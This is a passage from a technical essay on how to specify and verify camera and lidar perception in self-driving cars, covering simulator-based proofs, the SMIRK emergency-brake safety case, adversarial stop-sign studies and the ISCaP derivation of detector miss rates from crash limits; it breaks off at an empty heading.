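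Newer work replaces the hand-built scene with a reconstruction of a real one. A *Gaussian splat* scene represents a place as many soft, coloured blobs fitted to photographs of it. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) computes lower and upper bounds on every pixel for a whole range of camera positions in such a scene. These bounds could support a proof that a detector keeps finding a parked car as the vehicle approaches it. The car, road and buildings would look much as they do in reality, but the proof would cover only that street as it looked when it was photographed.

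All of these proofs assume that the simulator is realistic. Girard-Satabin and colleagues require its images to look sufficiently like real ones and its scenes to be sufficiently varied, and they note that nobody can characterise the set of plausible images exactly. They can verify detection only for simulated pedestrians.

### A network that draws the images

Full simulators are too complex for current verifiers, but a small neural network that imitates one may not be. In *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) trained such a network, called a *decoder*, to draw the view from a car given the car's distance from a lane marking and the angle between them. They fed its images to a second network, which estimates the distance. A verifier can treat the pair as one network with two inputs and prove that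 the estimate is within 0.25 metres of the true distance.

They collected 10,000 images from AirSim, a driving simulator, and reduced each to 16 by 16 black-and-white pixels. They divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells, each about 13 centimetres by 0.6 degrees. In 208 hours, the verifier proved 218 cells correct, found counterexamples in 56 and reached no answer in 126. In a second experiment, the decoder also learned to draw gaps in the lane marking. Even with the tolerance doubled to 0.5 metres, the verifier proved only 89 of 242 cells correct.

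Speed has improved since then, as results on a similar problem in the 2025 competition showed, but the proofs still depend on the decoder. Serrano and colleagues describe their result as correctness "modulo the learned decoder". In their check, the decoder's images averaged 0.823 against the training images on a standard similarity score, where 1 means identical. The training images were simplified pictures from a simulator. A proof is supposed to cover the worst case, and an average doesn't show how bad the worst image is.

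The decoder and the network being verified learned from the same images, so they may share gaps. If those images included no worn markings, the decoder would never draw them and the verifier would never test the network on them. *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) links the two more closely, since its image generator and the network it audits use the same first stage to encode the image. This simplifies the proof, but any feature that stage discards is missing from both.

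### A network that defines "stop sign"

Xie and colleagues went further and put a neural network into the specification itself. If f is the network that controls the car and g is a separate network trained to recognise stop signs, their requirement is:

for every image x, if g(x) is "yes", then f(x) is "decelerate".

A stop sign is now defined as any image that g classifies as one. In the experiments, f classified images and had to agree with g about the class. For ten classes of German traffic signs, at 16 by 16 pixels, every network checked met this requirement. For handwritten digits, the verifier found a counterexample in every case except one, where it ran out of time. The paper attributes the success with traffic signs to the low resolution.

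Agreement between two networks does not show that either is correct. If f and g both miss a faded stop sign, the requirement does not apply to that image, because g answered "no", and the proof can still succeed. If g never answered "yes", the requirement would be true of any f. When the two networks disagree, a person has to look at the image and decide which is wrong.

Xie and colleagues anticipated that f and g might share errors. They advise training g on different data, preferably with a different design, and suggest that public repositories, regulators or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply reference networks. This would help because a supplier could test one definition thoroughly for many manufacturers to use. However, a sign obscured by mud or darkness is likely to be hard for both networks to recognise. The verifier also has to analyse g along with f, so g must be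 small, and the traffic-sign versions had just three hidden layers of five neurons. It is doubtful that such a small network could define stop signs reliably, and if a larger one could, a manufacturer would want to use it in the car.

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, used CLIP, a large network trained on images and their captions, as the reference for what a picture shows. CLIP can score how well a picture fits a phrase such as "has wheels", so an engineer can require, for instance, that whenever a classifier answers "truck", the picture fits "wheels" better than "ears". To avoid analysing CLIP's image network, they fitted a linear formula that translates the classifier's internal values into CLIP's, and ran the verifier on the translated values. The proof therefore depends on the accuracy of this translation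 and of CLIP's scores, which they checked statistically.

### Patterns of active neurons

Geng and colleagues define the inputs to cover by the activations of neurons in the network under test. For each class, they look for a pattern of neurons that are active for its examples and neurons that are inactive, and leave the remaining neurons free. They then use a verifier to try to prove that every input that produces this pattern receives the right class. To cover as many inputs as possible, their basic method frees one neuron at a time and keeps the change if the proof still succeeds.

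On the slice of ACAS Xu where three balls covered 4.23% of the "weak left" region, a pattern learned from the same three points covered 10.61%. A pattern learned from the whole region covered 26.36%, and freeing unnecessary neurons raised that to 32.43%. This large gain required no simulator or second network, but about two thirds of the region remained uncovered. For VGG-19, a large image classifier, the team could estimate the patterns but not verify them.

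Coverage could be measured on ACAS Xu because the right advice is known throughout the region. There is no comparable map of which images show pedestrians. If the network fails to recognise a pedestrian, she will probably not produce the "pedestrian" pattern, so the same failure that makes the car miss her also leaves her outside the proof.

### The regress

Let P be the set of images that show a pedestrian within the ODD, and let C be the set that a proof covers. The proof establishes that the detector is right on C. To conclude that it is right on the road, engineers also need to know that C contains every image in P. No verifier can prove this, because nobody can write down P. Each method instead relies on an assumption it doesn't prove, and how real images can fall outside C depends on the method.

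| Input condition | What engineers must trust | A real input it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Physical change to a photograph | The photograph and the camera geometry | The same pedestrian in another pose |
| Learned characteriser | Its answers on new images | A bend it doesn't recognise |
| Simulator | The realism and variety of its scenes | A person carrying a mattress, if no model does |
| Learned image generator | Its drawings and training data | A lane marking worn in an unfamiliar way |
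| Second network as definition | That its errors differ from the first network's | A muddy stop sign that both miss |
| Neuron activation pattern | The network's own internal values | A pedestrian it fails to recognise |

Replacing one trusted component with another can still be progress. Engineers can inspect a simulator's parameters and compare its images with photographs taken from the same spot. Serrano and colleagues present their method as a complement to testing, and expect better measures of image realism to strengthen it. Girard-Satabin and colleagues compare theirs to the coding rules for safety-critical software, which make programming more awkward in exchange for assurance.

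The regress is a much smaller problem for counterexamples than for proofs. If the verifier reports that the estimate fails at 2.8 metres and an angle of eight degrees, an engineer can park a car there and take a picture. The failure is either real or caused by a flaw in the generator, and both are useful to know about.

Proofs about stand-in images lack a measure of how far those images are from real ones. *QuantileGS* (2026) partly addresses this by using conformal prediction to bound the colour errors in new views of Gaussian splat scenes. In principle, such a bound could extend a simulator proof to real images. If every real image lay within r grey levels of some rendered one, a proof that covered a ball of radius r around every rendered image would cover the real images too. The combined guarantee would be statistical, because conformal prediction is. The size of r is a harder obstacle.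 Rounding an image to whole grey levels can alone change a pixel by half a level, which is probably already several times more than the runway detector's best white-noise proofs allowed.

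## What counts as a safe output from a detector?

Even if engineers could describe every image a proof should cover, they would still have to decide which bounding boxes to accept for each one. Every detector would fail the strictest rule, which accepts only outputs that equal the ground truth, mostly through errors that make no difference to the car, such as a box a few pixels too wide. Czarnecki and Salay judge errors by their consequences. Overlooking slightly rough tarmac makes the ride bumpier, but overlooking a large pothole is a safety problem.

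Developers usually fall back on an average, such as the share of labelled pedestrians detected in a test set. It gives every pedestrian the same weight. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, 50 of them 10 metres from the car and the rest much farther away. A detector that misses only the nearest 50 scores 95%, the same as one that misses only 50 pedestrians at 100 metres. At 50 km/h, a car 100 metres from a pedestrian has about six seconds before it must brake. At 10 metres it can no longer stop in time, but braking hard at once would cut the impact speed from 50 km/h to about 21 km/h.

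A better output condition would depend on the situation:

for every image x and every situation c in which the camera could record it, f(x) lies in Y(c).

Here Y(c) is the set of outputs after which the vehicle can still avoid harm, given its speed, the earlier frames and the rest of its software. A single image doesn't reveal how fast the car is going, so the detector's output has to be acceptable at every speed the car could have been going when the image was taken. Nobody knows how to write Y(c) in full, so developers replace it with a few percentages and distances, which they rarely publish.

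### An emergency brake with a published safety case

SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system, is an exception. A group of Swedish companies and research institutes built it in a driving simulator, and Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for its learned component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, along with the code and data. SMIRK is a demonstrator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

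The top-level requirement for one pedestrian emergency braking system is that the car brakes "if and only if collision with a pedestrian on collision course is imminent". This rules out both failing to brake for a pedestrian the car is about to hit and braking unnecessarily. The requirement describes the car's behaviour and doesn't mention the detector's bounding boxes.

SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead and calculates how long the car would take to hit each one if neither changed speed or direction. When that time falls below four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to a small YOLO detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a "safety cage" checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data and whether the detection is physically plausible (for example, the pedestrian can't be in midair). If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full power.

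For this arrangement, the team wrote six performance requirements. The detector must:

- identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%
- miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres
- produce false positives in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres
- miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one frame out of five, in 99% of five-frame sequences
- place pedestrians within 80 metres no more than 50 centimetres from their true position
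- process at least ten images a second

The team kept the operational design domain as small as it could. SMIRK operates at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, in dry daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. Pedestrians are always upright, so a person lying in the road, like the woman under the Cruise taxi, is outside SMIRK's requirements.

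### Where the numbers came from

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building a safety case around a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Developers define the component's role in the system, write safety requirements for the model, and then collect data, train the model, verify it and test it inside the complete system. They end each stage by writing an argument that links their claims to the evidence. For SMIRK, this process produced 34 documents and data sets.

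Developers define the output condition in the second stage, when they turn a requirement on the system into requirements on the model. In the guidance's running example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. For the model, this becomes a rule that no bounding box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. A tester can check that rule automatically, but it is only loosely connected to safety, because a box that is 15% too wide is unlikely to make a car hit someone.

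Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people implicitly want from a perception system and the explicit requirements engineers can test. They consider even a credible set of requirements very hard to formalise. They also warn against relying on a single measure, because errors of the same kind can differ in severity. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 is much less dangerous than misreading it as 70.

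AMLAS covers only the learned component and assumes that the requirements passed down from the vehicle level are correct. The York group later published SACE, separate guidance for the whole system. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes SACE as sitting above AMLAS.

SMIRK's 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, whose examples are only illustrative. That example draws on *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi, 2020), from which SMIRK adapted most of its requirements. The 50-centimetre limit also appears in an AMLAS example about labelling data. A 2019 study by Henriksson and colleagues inspired the limits on misses and false positives.

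The four-second threshold has a firmer basis. It comes from an earlier research system, and the SMIRK team checked it against the car's braking distances at different speeds. It also fits the 80-metre limit, since a car at 70 km/h covers about 78 metres in four seconds.

The team gives no comparable calculation for the percentages. It confirmed in tests that a detector could reach 93%, but this doesn't show that a car would be safe with a detector that barely meets that limit. The detector the team tested in the complete system was far better than required, so those tests provide little evidence about what would happen if it missed 7% of nearby pedestrians.

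### Results that look better than they are

Engineers who had not worked on the model tested it on 208,884 new images. The images showed three simulated figures new to the detector (a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker), plus cubes and pyramids meant to trigger false alarms. The table compares the results with the limits.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with safety cage |
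|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, well within the limit of 50. With the safety cage, the testers concluded, SMIRK met every requirement.

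Some of the published figures are less reassuring. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, but the testers applied a limit of 3%. With the safety cage, the result was 2.3%, so SMIRK passed the test without meeting the written requirement. The first row is also odd. The testers divided the number of correct detections by the total number of images, including those with nobody in them, so even a perfect detector would have scored only about 96%.

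Averaging over all three figures also hid a problem with one of them. The safety cage increased misses within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. All the additional misses were within 50 metres of the car, and 92% involved the construction worker. Each figure walked through the same 616 scenarios, so about a third of the images show him, and his miss rate within 50 metres works out at more than 8%. That is above the 7% limit, although the average for all three is well below it. The safety cage is meant to reject anything that doesn't resemble the training data, which included no one dressed like a road worker.

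SMIRK with its safety cage did even worse with people at the edge of the image, missing 22% of pedestrians whose bounding boxes touched the edge. These people are often close to the car and about to step in front of it. Borg and colleagues recorded this weakness in their log of erroneous behaviour, but it barely affects the overall score because there were only 1,031 such images.

The tests of the complete system went better. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, including four with the construction worker, and never braked for a cone, cube, sphere or pyramid. The car still hit two pedestrians. One started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 58 km/h and had hardly slowed down before the impact. In the other collision, braking reduced the car's speed from 40 to 11 km/h. SMIRK met its top-level requirement both times, because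 the requirement is to start braking, not to avoid the collision.

### When a "false positive" is the right answer

SMIRK's testers counted a box as a false positive if its IoU with the labelled box was below 0.5. They counted a miss only if the detector drew no box.

Borg and colleagues show two false positives in which the detector's box marks a real pedestrian. In one image, the box is much smaller than the labelled one, with an IoU of 0.3. That label is questionable, because a single pixel of the pedestrian below the visible arm probably made it much larger. In the other image, the detector's box is much too large, with an IoU of 0.4. If either pedestrian had been on a collision course, braking would have been correct, and SMIRK would have met its top-level requirement even though its detector failed the image test.

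These cases made up a large part of the results. Of the detector's 330 false positives within 80 metres, roughly half were pyramids and half were children. After the safety cage rejected all the pyramids, 23 false positives remained. Most were distant children, whose boxes are so small that a slight error is enough to put them below the limit. Borg and colleagues point out that braking for these children would have been appropriate. They found the scoring so counterintuitive that they recommend internal training on what a false positive means, and they use a separate term, "ghost braking", for a car that brakes when it shouldn't.

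A proof that every box has an IoU of at least 0.5 would have the same problem. Engineers could spend weeks trying to prove a detector correct on images where its answer was already good enough, and the condition would give no extra weight to the nearest pedestrians.

### Missed pedestrians and phantom braking

Reducing misses usually increases phantom braking, which SMIRK calls "ghost braking." SMIRK's hazard analysis rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe event but phantom braking as the harder one to control. A driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, but has no chance to counteract a sudden full stop. This reasoning applies only to a car with an attentive driver. In a driverless taxi, nobody can brake for the missed pedestrian, so the same detector output would be more dangerous.

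In SMIRK, the limit on false positives determined how cautious the detector would be. The team set the confidence threshold at 0.448 because that value met the limit, with some margin, on the development data. The detector then exceeded the limit on new shapes, and the safety cage had to remove the excess. Within 80 metres, the cage removed 307 false positives, some of which were children, and added 2,762 misses, about nine for every false positive removed.

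Once the cage has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting that object whatever later frames show, which makes each mistake more serious. The rule suits a simulator in which only one thing is ever on the road, and it stops the car from braking for a cone that briefly looks human. But if the cage wrongly rejects a pedestrian in one frame, SMIRK ignores that person for the rest of the approach.

Even the limit of 0.1% is hard to interpret without knowing the rest of the system. At ten images a second, one false positive per thousand images is one every 100 seconds, which would be intolerable if each one made the car brake. That rate is far more acceptable in SMIRK, where the software checks the camera image only after the radar has reported an imminent collision. The false positive rate also depends on the test images, 97% of which show a pedestrian. In the images without a pedestrian, the detector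 alone misclassified a shape as a person about 3% of the time, more than ten times the rate in the table.

Uber delayed emergency braking by one second because of the same conflict. A better detector or a second sensor can reduce both errors, but for any given system somebody has to make a value judgment about how many phantom stops to accept to avoid missing one pedestrian.

### Stop signs that disappeared without consequence

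Researchers can make a detector miss a stop sign by adding printed patterns to the sign. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) investigated whether cars would then fail to stop. They printed full-size signs with published patterns and filmed them on a real road from 45 metres down to 4. Across four detectors, the patterns hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, averaged over distance.

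The team then ran a simulated car with a conventional tracker, planner and controller at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times at each speed. Wherever the car reliably stopped for an unaltered sign, it also stopped for every altered one.

Most of the misses did no harm because they happened at longer distances, before the car had to brake. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres from one of the altered signs, the detector still found it in 90% of frames, so the tracker had a firm record of the sign in time for the car to stop.

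The 71% figure is also less impressive than it seems. It comes from tests of YOLOv2, an old detector that found no signs of any kind between 20 and 45 metres. By the same measure, YOLOv2 missed an unaltered stop sign about 66% of the time.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the patterns to account for the whole vehicle, and the car ran the stop sign in about 70% of runs on average. One redesigned pattern hid the sign from the newer YOLOv5 in 62% of frames, less than the 71% that had caused no violations. Yet at 35 mph, the car ran the sign in every run with this pattern. Ranking the two cases by average miss rate would wrongly rate the harmless one as more dangerous.

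Even the original patterns caused violations in other set-ups, so this result doesn't show that altered signs are safe in general. With YOLOv5 at 35 mph and gentler braking of 3.4 metres per second squared, the car ran the sign in 20% of runs with one published set of tracker settings and in 50% with another. With braking at 6 metres per second squared, it always stopped. Pedestrians were at greater risk. An existing pattern, printed on a T-shirt, led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs on average, and a redesigned one in 82%.

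The simulation probably made the car look safer than it would be, because it treated misses in consecutive frames as independent. The simulator deleted the sign from each new frame at random, with the probability measured at that distance, rather than replaying the filmed frames. In one of the study's settings, the tracker drops a sign after six missed frames in a row. If the detector misses 10% of frames independently, the chance that any given six frames are all misses is one in a million. On a road, consecutive frames look almost alike, so whatever hides the sign in one frame will often hide it in the next. If the detector still missed 10% of frames, but in blocks of six or more, the tracker would regularly lose the sign.

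### Small errors that caused collisions

A detector can also score very well and still cause a crash. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023), Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues at Five AI, a British self-driving company, looked for such cases. They scored perception with the nuScenes detection score, a common measure that combines the share of objects found with errors in position, heading and other properties. They also used a stricter version that penalises long unbroken gaps in detection.

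The team tested two planners in five simulated scenarios, such as overtaking a parked car or turning left across oncoming traffic. They first adjusted the system until typical detector errors, sampled at random 100 times per scenario, caused no collisions. They then searched by computer for sequences of errors that would cause a collision while keeping the perception score as high as possible.

The search succeeded in all five scenarios. Most of the sequences it found scored higher than 99% of a leading detector's results on real driving data. In the left turn, the planner caused a collision after perception had detected another car correctly 389 times and missed it once, a miss rate of about 0.3%. The average position error was 6 centimetres. If SMIRK's limits applied to cars instead of pedestrians, the miss rate would be well within the 7% limit, and the position error would probably be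 within the 50-centimetre limit.

The order of the errors explains part of this. In some of the sequences, the reported position shifted slightly in the same direction from frame to frame. If a detector running at ten frames a second places a car 10 centimetres farther left in each frame, the tracker estimates that the car is moving left at one metre per second. The planner then reacts to a movement that isn't happening. A score that averages the size of the position errors is the same whether they alternate between left and right and cancel out or all point the same way.

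These failures may be very rare on real roads. When Sadeghi and colleagues made small random changes to the sequences, most of the collisions disappeared, so the dangerous combinations seem to be isolated. The individual errors were quite likely under a statistical model of the detector's errors, but the team could not calculate the total probability of all the sequences that would cause a crash. They therefore could not determine whether the risk was acceptable.

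The two experiments show that a simple limit on average detector error can't define a safe output. A limit strict enough to exclude the left-turn collision would reject almost every detector in use, as well as the many errors in the stop-sign study that had no effect on the car. A useful condition would have to account for the timing, duration and direction of errors. Czarnecki and Salay propose a condition of this kind, with detection ranges, timing and limits on uncertainty that vary with the driving situation.

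### Requirements that fall behind the software

Even a good output condition can become outdated. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners from automotive companies and three researchers between March and June 2025. *Requirements debt* is their term for incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated requirements that a team will have to fix later at greater cost.

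The interviewees said the software changes faster than its documentation. When developers retrain a network, its behaviour changes, but the accuracy thresholds and acceptance criteria may stay the same. Saeeda and Abraham call this growing mismatch "semantic drift". Each update also needs new tests, and a backlog grows when updates arrive faster than the team can verify them. A new camera or lidar adds to the work because its range and resolution affect requirements throughout the system.

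Some requirements are never written down. When a team extends a detector to also predict where people will go, everyone may assume a certain reaction time or level of confidence without specifying it, which leaves testers with no criterion to test against. Reaction time and confidence are the time-dependent properties that mattered in the stop-sign and planner experiments.

The study is based on what 16 people, mostly in the Swedish car industry, said about their work. It doesn't measure how common requirements debt is or connect it to any crash. But SMIRK suggests the problem is easy to run into. Its team formally inspected the requirements and published everything, yet the limit for five-frame sequences still differs between the requirement and the test.

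The interviewees also differed on how to judge a detector's overall performance. A solution architect described calculating accuracy for many scenarios, and then "you take the worst scenario". A machine-learning engineer mainly required that any regression in a new version be "justified by an improvement somewhere else". Suppose a new version finds many more cyclists but misses a few more children at dusk, already the detector's weakest scenario. The engineer could approve it as an improvement, but the architect would score it lower than the old version.

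## Can detector requirements be derived from the crashes to be prevented?

The 93% accuracy required of SMIRK's detector came from an example in a guidance document. An engineer could instead start from the crash rate allowed for the vehicle and work back to the frames in which its detector is allowed to miss something. Czarnecki and Salay had proposed deriving perception requirements from a hazard analysis, and they later worked out the arithmetic with colleagues at the University of Waterloo and the car-parts maker DENSO. *The missing link* (Salay et al., 2021) calls the result the Integration Safety Case for Perception, or ISCaP.

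The link in the title connects claims about the vehicle to claims about the detector. In one earlier template for safety cases, the top-level claim was a limit of 89 crashes per million miles, and the lowest-level claim was that the detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of images. The template didn't explain how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

### From a crash to a frame

ISCaP treats driving as a series of *states*, snapshots taken once per frame, and sets an upper limit on the probability that a randomly chosen state is a crash caused by misperception. Nobody can estimate that probability directly, so engineers split it up by hazard. For each hazard they define a *hazardous misperception pattern*, which has two parts:

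- a situation in which a particular wrong move by the vehicle would end in a crash
- the sequences of misperceptions that would cause the vehicle to make that move

For example, the situation might be a car waiting to turn left while another approaches. The sequences would include only those in which the detector misses or misplaces the oncoming car for long enough that the waiting car starts its turn when it should wait.

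If S is the situation and M is a sequence of misperceptions that fits the pattern, the crash probability for that pattern is

P(S) × P(M given S) × P(crash given S and M).

The first factor depends on the roads and traffic, and the last on how the vehicle moves. The detector mainly affects the middle one. The limit for the whole vehicle is the sum of the products for all the patterns, plus an allowance for unlisted hazards.

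### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues analysed one pattern, in which a car travelling at up to 40 km/h approaches a stationary one. The moving car's detector, PointPillars, finds objects in lidar scans at ten frames a second. Normally the car brakes gently, at 2.01 metres per second squared, and stops 4 metres short of the stationary car. If the tracker loses the stationary car, the planner treats the road as clear and the moving car stops braking.

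The team used physics and simulation to find the shortest dangerous interruption, which lasts 0.48 seconds and begins 19.65 metres from the stationary car. The result is easy to check by hand. At that point, the approaching car has braked gently to 7.9 metres per second. It then accelerates as hard as it can, and 0.48 seconds later it is travelling at 9.4 metres per second with 15.5 metres left. Its strongest braking is 2.86 metres per second squared, so it needs 15.4 metres to stop, and any longer interruption would cause a collision.

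At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds rounds up to five frames. The tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive misses, so a crash takes at least 14 missed frames. Braking gently from 40 km/h takes about 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames. The pattern is therefore at least 14 misses anywhere within at most 55 frames. This definition is cautious because two separate runs of seven misses would fit it without the tracker ever losing the car. The team also assumed that every approach that fits the pattern ends in a crash, which sets the last factor to 1.

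To estimate the miss rate, they ran the detector on frames with a car ahead from KITTI, a public dataset recorded around Karlsruhe in clear daylight. They then added a margin for sampling error at 99% confidence. If the detector misses each frame with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames is

the sum, for k from 14 to 55, of C(55, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ,

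where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. The team did the calculation separately for crowded scenes, those with more than ten objects within 40 metres.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper bound used for p | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
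| Upper bound on share of scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution to the total | 0.0000112 | 0.0000886 |

The contributions add up to about 0.0001, or one crash in 10,000 encounters with a stopped car. The team assumed one such encounter every 500 metres. The car covers 1.11 metres per state, so about 0.0022 of states end an encounter. Multiplying this fraction by 0.0001 gives a limit of 2.2 crashes in 10 million states.

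Salay and colleagues don't convert this limit into driving time, but at ten states a second it allows roughly one crash every 126 hours, or every 5,000 km at 40 km/h. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) calculate in *MTBF Model for AVs* that human drivers on German motorways go about 130,000 hours between accidents with severe or fatal injuries. This gap of about a thousandfold is large for a single hazard, even though many collisions at ISCaP's low speeds would be less serious and the 126 hours is a cautious bound for an academic detector.

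Crowded scenes contribute 89% of the total, and Salay and colleagues call them the dominant source of risk. Yet the detector's measured miss rate was lower in crowded scenes than in ordinary ones. The upper bound on the miss rate is higher for crowded scenes only because the margin of error is wide, with just three misses in 67 frames. The margin should probably be even wider, because the team used a normal approximation, which works poorly with so few misses. An exact binomial interval puts the upper bound near 0.15 instead of 0.110, which would raise the total more than tenfold.

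### Misses that come together

Like the stop-sign simulation, the formula treats misses in different frames as independent. Under that assumption, the chance of 14 misses in a row in ordinary scenes is about one in 10¹⁵ per approach. A real run of 14 would almost certainly have a single cause, such as an oddly shaped car or a surface that reflects laser light poorly.

Salay and colleagues concede this. They consider independence reasonable for typical cars but expect a detector that misses an unusual car once to keep missing it. They suggest a separate formula for such cars.

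The difference could be large. In the extreme case, the detector misses each car either in all 55 frames or in none. The probability of a crash per encounter then equals the miss rate per frame, which is about 7% when the two bounds are weighted by scene type. That is about 700 times the published figure, or one crash every 7 km.

No real detector is likely to be that bad, but consistently missing a few cars would be enough to exceed the bound. Suppose that, for one stopped car in 1,000, the detector misses the car in every frame. This adds a tenth of a percentage point to the miss rate per frame, far too little to notice in 1,546 test frames. But it adds 0.001 to the crash probability per encounter, which makes the total 11 times the published figure.

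*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund et al., 2020) avoids the problem by assuming the worst-case dependence between frames. It considers a simpler car that brakes as soon as one frame shows an object within a set distance. The car crashes only if every frame in which braking would still help is wrong. Whatever the dependence between frames, the probability of a crash can't exceed the error probability of the most reliable of these frames. If each of five frames has a 10% chance of a miss, the probability of missing all five could be as high as 10%. The paper assumes independence only to show that a system is unsafe, because a crash rate that is too high with independent errors will also be too high with errors that cluster.

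With this method, a car has fewer than one collision per 100,000 km if it meets fewer than one stationary object per 100 km and its error probability in its most reliable frame is below one in 1,000. The evidence needed is also manageable. For a target of one collision per million km, one calculation requires about 16,000 test samples and a survey of 26,500 km of road for obstacles. This gives 90% confidence, and the test has a good chance of succeeding if the true rates are half those permitted.

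The worst-case assumption makes the requirement on the detector much stricter. Suppose a manufacturer wants no more than one stopped-car crash in 130,000 hours. ISCaP's car meets 80 stopped cars an hour, so it may hit about one in ten million. If misses are independent, the formula permits a miss rate of about 4.5% per frame. In the worst case, where the detector misses a car in every frame or in none, the permitted rate is one in ten million. The two requirements differ by a factor of several hundred thousand, so a developer needs to know how misses cluster to choose between them.

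### How long real misses last

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the effect of clustering in a simulator. Their car, running the open-source Apollo driving software, followed another vehicle to a red light while the simulator hid that vehicle from the planner for varying periods. They could change the overall detection rate and the typical length of a gap in detection separately. Detecting the vehicle more often reduced collisions, but only up to a rate of about 75%. Gap length mattered much more, and with short enough gaps the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate.

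Short gaps were still harmful in some situations. When the tracker kept losing a pedestrian who was crossing the road, the software couldn't estimate her speed, so it didn't predict that she would step in front of the car. Uber's software failed in much the same way in Tempe.

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated motorway driving in which the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and collisions followed in 27.3% of runs. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object, and braking started 0.6 seconds late on average. The 0.4-second threshold is close to ISCaP's 0.48 seconds, although the speeds and software differ.

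Recorded driving data suggests that gaps can last far longer than this. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, ran three detection and tracking systems on two public datasets. In one recording, a system that combines lidar and camera data failed to match a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, or around 160 frames at ten frames a second. That is more than ten times as many frames as ISCaP's pattern requires. In another recording, it missed the vehicle ahead for 19 seconds, or 38 frames at that dataset's two frames a second.

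In these examples, Kaul and colleagues counted a vehicle as missed if no reported box had its centre within 2 metres of the true centre, so a box 2.1 metres off would count as a miss even though a planner could probably handle that error. They picked the examples to illustrate their method, so the examples show that very long gaps occur but not how often.

Long gaps in detection often have an obvious physical cause. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) compares random misses with a model of real lidar detection that has a similar average rate. In the model, a truck ahead creates a lasting area where the lidar detects nothing. Unfamiliar objects can also cause long gaps, even when nothing blocks the view. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a simulation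 in which Apollo never detected a deer at a junction and hit it.

A monitor that recognised these gaps as they began would help, but current monitors are weak. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor trained to predict, from a lidar detector's internal activity, whether the detector is missing a road user in the corridor ahead. The detector missed at least one in 15% of the test frames. Given one frame with a miss and one without, a monitor that used single frames correctly identified the one with the miss 68.6% of the time, and a monitor that used four frames in sequence did so 70.4% of the time. To catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the four-frame monitor would also raise false alarms on 76% of the frames without one. A version of the monitor could predict misses 1.5 seconds ahead almost as well as misses in the current frame, and Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this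 may be partly because errors persist.

Applying ISCaP requires knowing how often a detector loses a stopped car for 14 frames during an approach, which none of these results measure. Developers could report this number. *Following the Flow* (2026) already reports a similar figure, the longest run of misses for each target, for small objects seen by event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole images.

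A second sensor can break up a long run if it fails for different reasons. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) relies on this to reach a target of one dangerous sensing mistake in a billion hours. If two sensing systems fail almost independently, engineers can test each on around 100,000 examples instead of the combination on a billion. Low sun that blinds a camera leaves radar unaffected, so independence is more plausible between sensors than between frames. But sensors can also fail together, since a truck that hides a pedestrian from the camera usually hides her from the lidar too.

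### What else the derivation assumes

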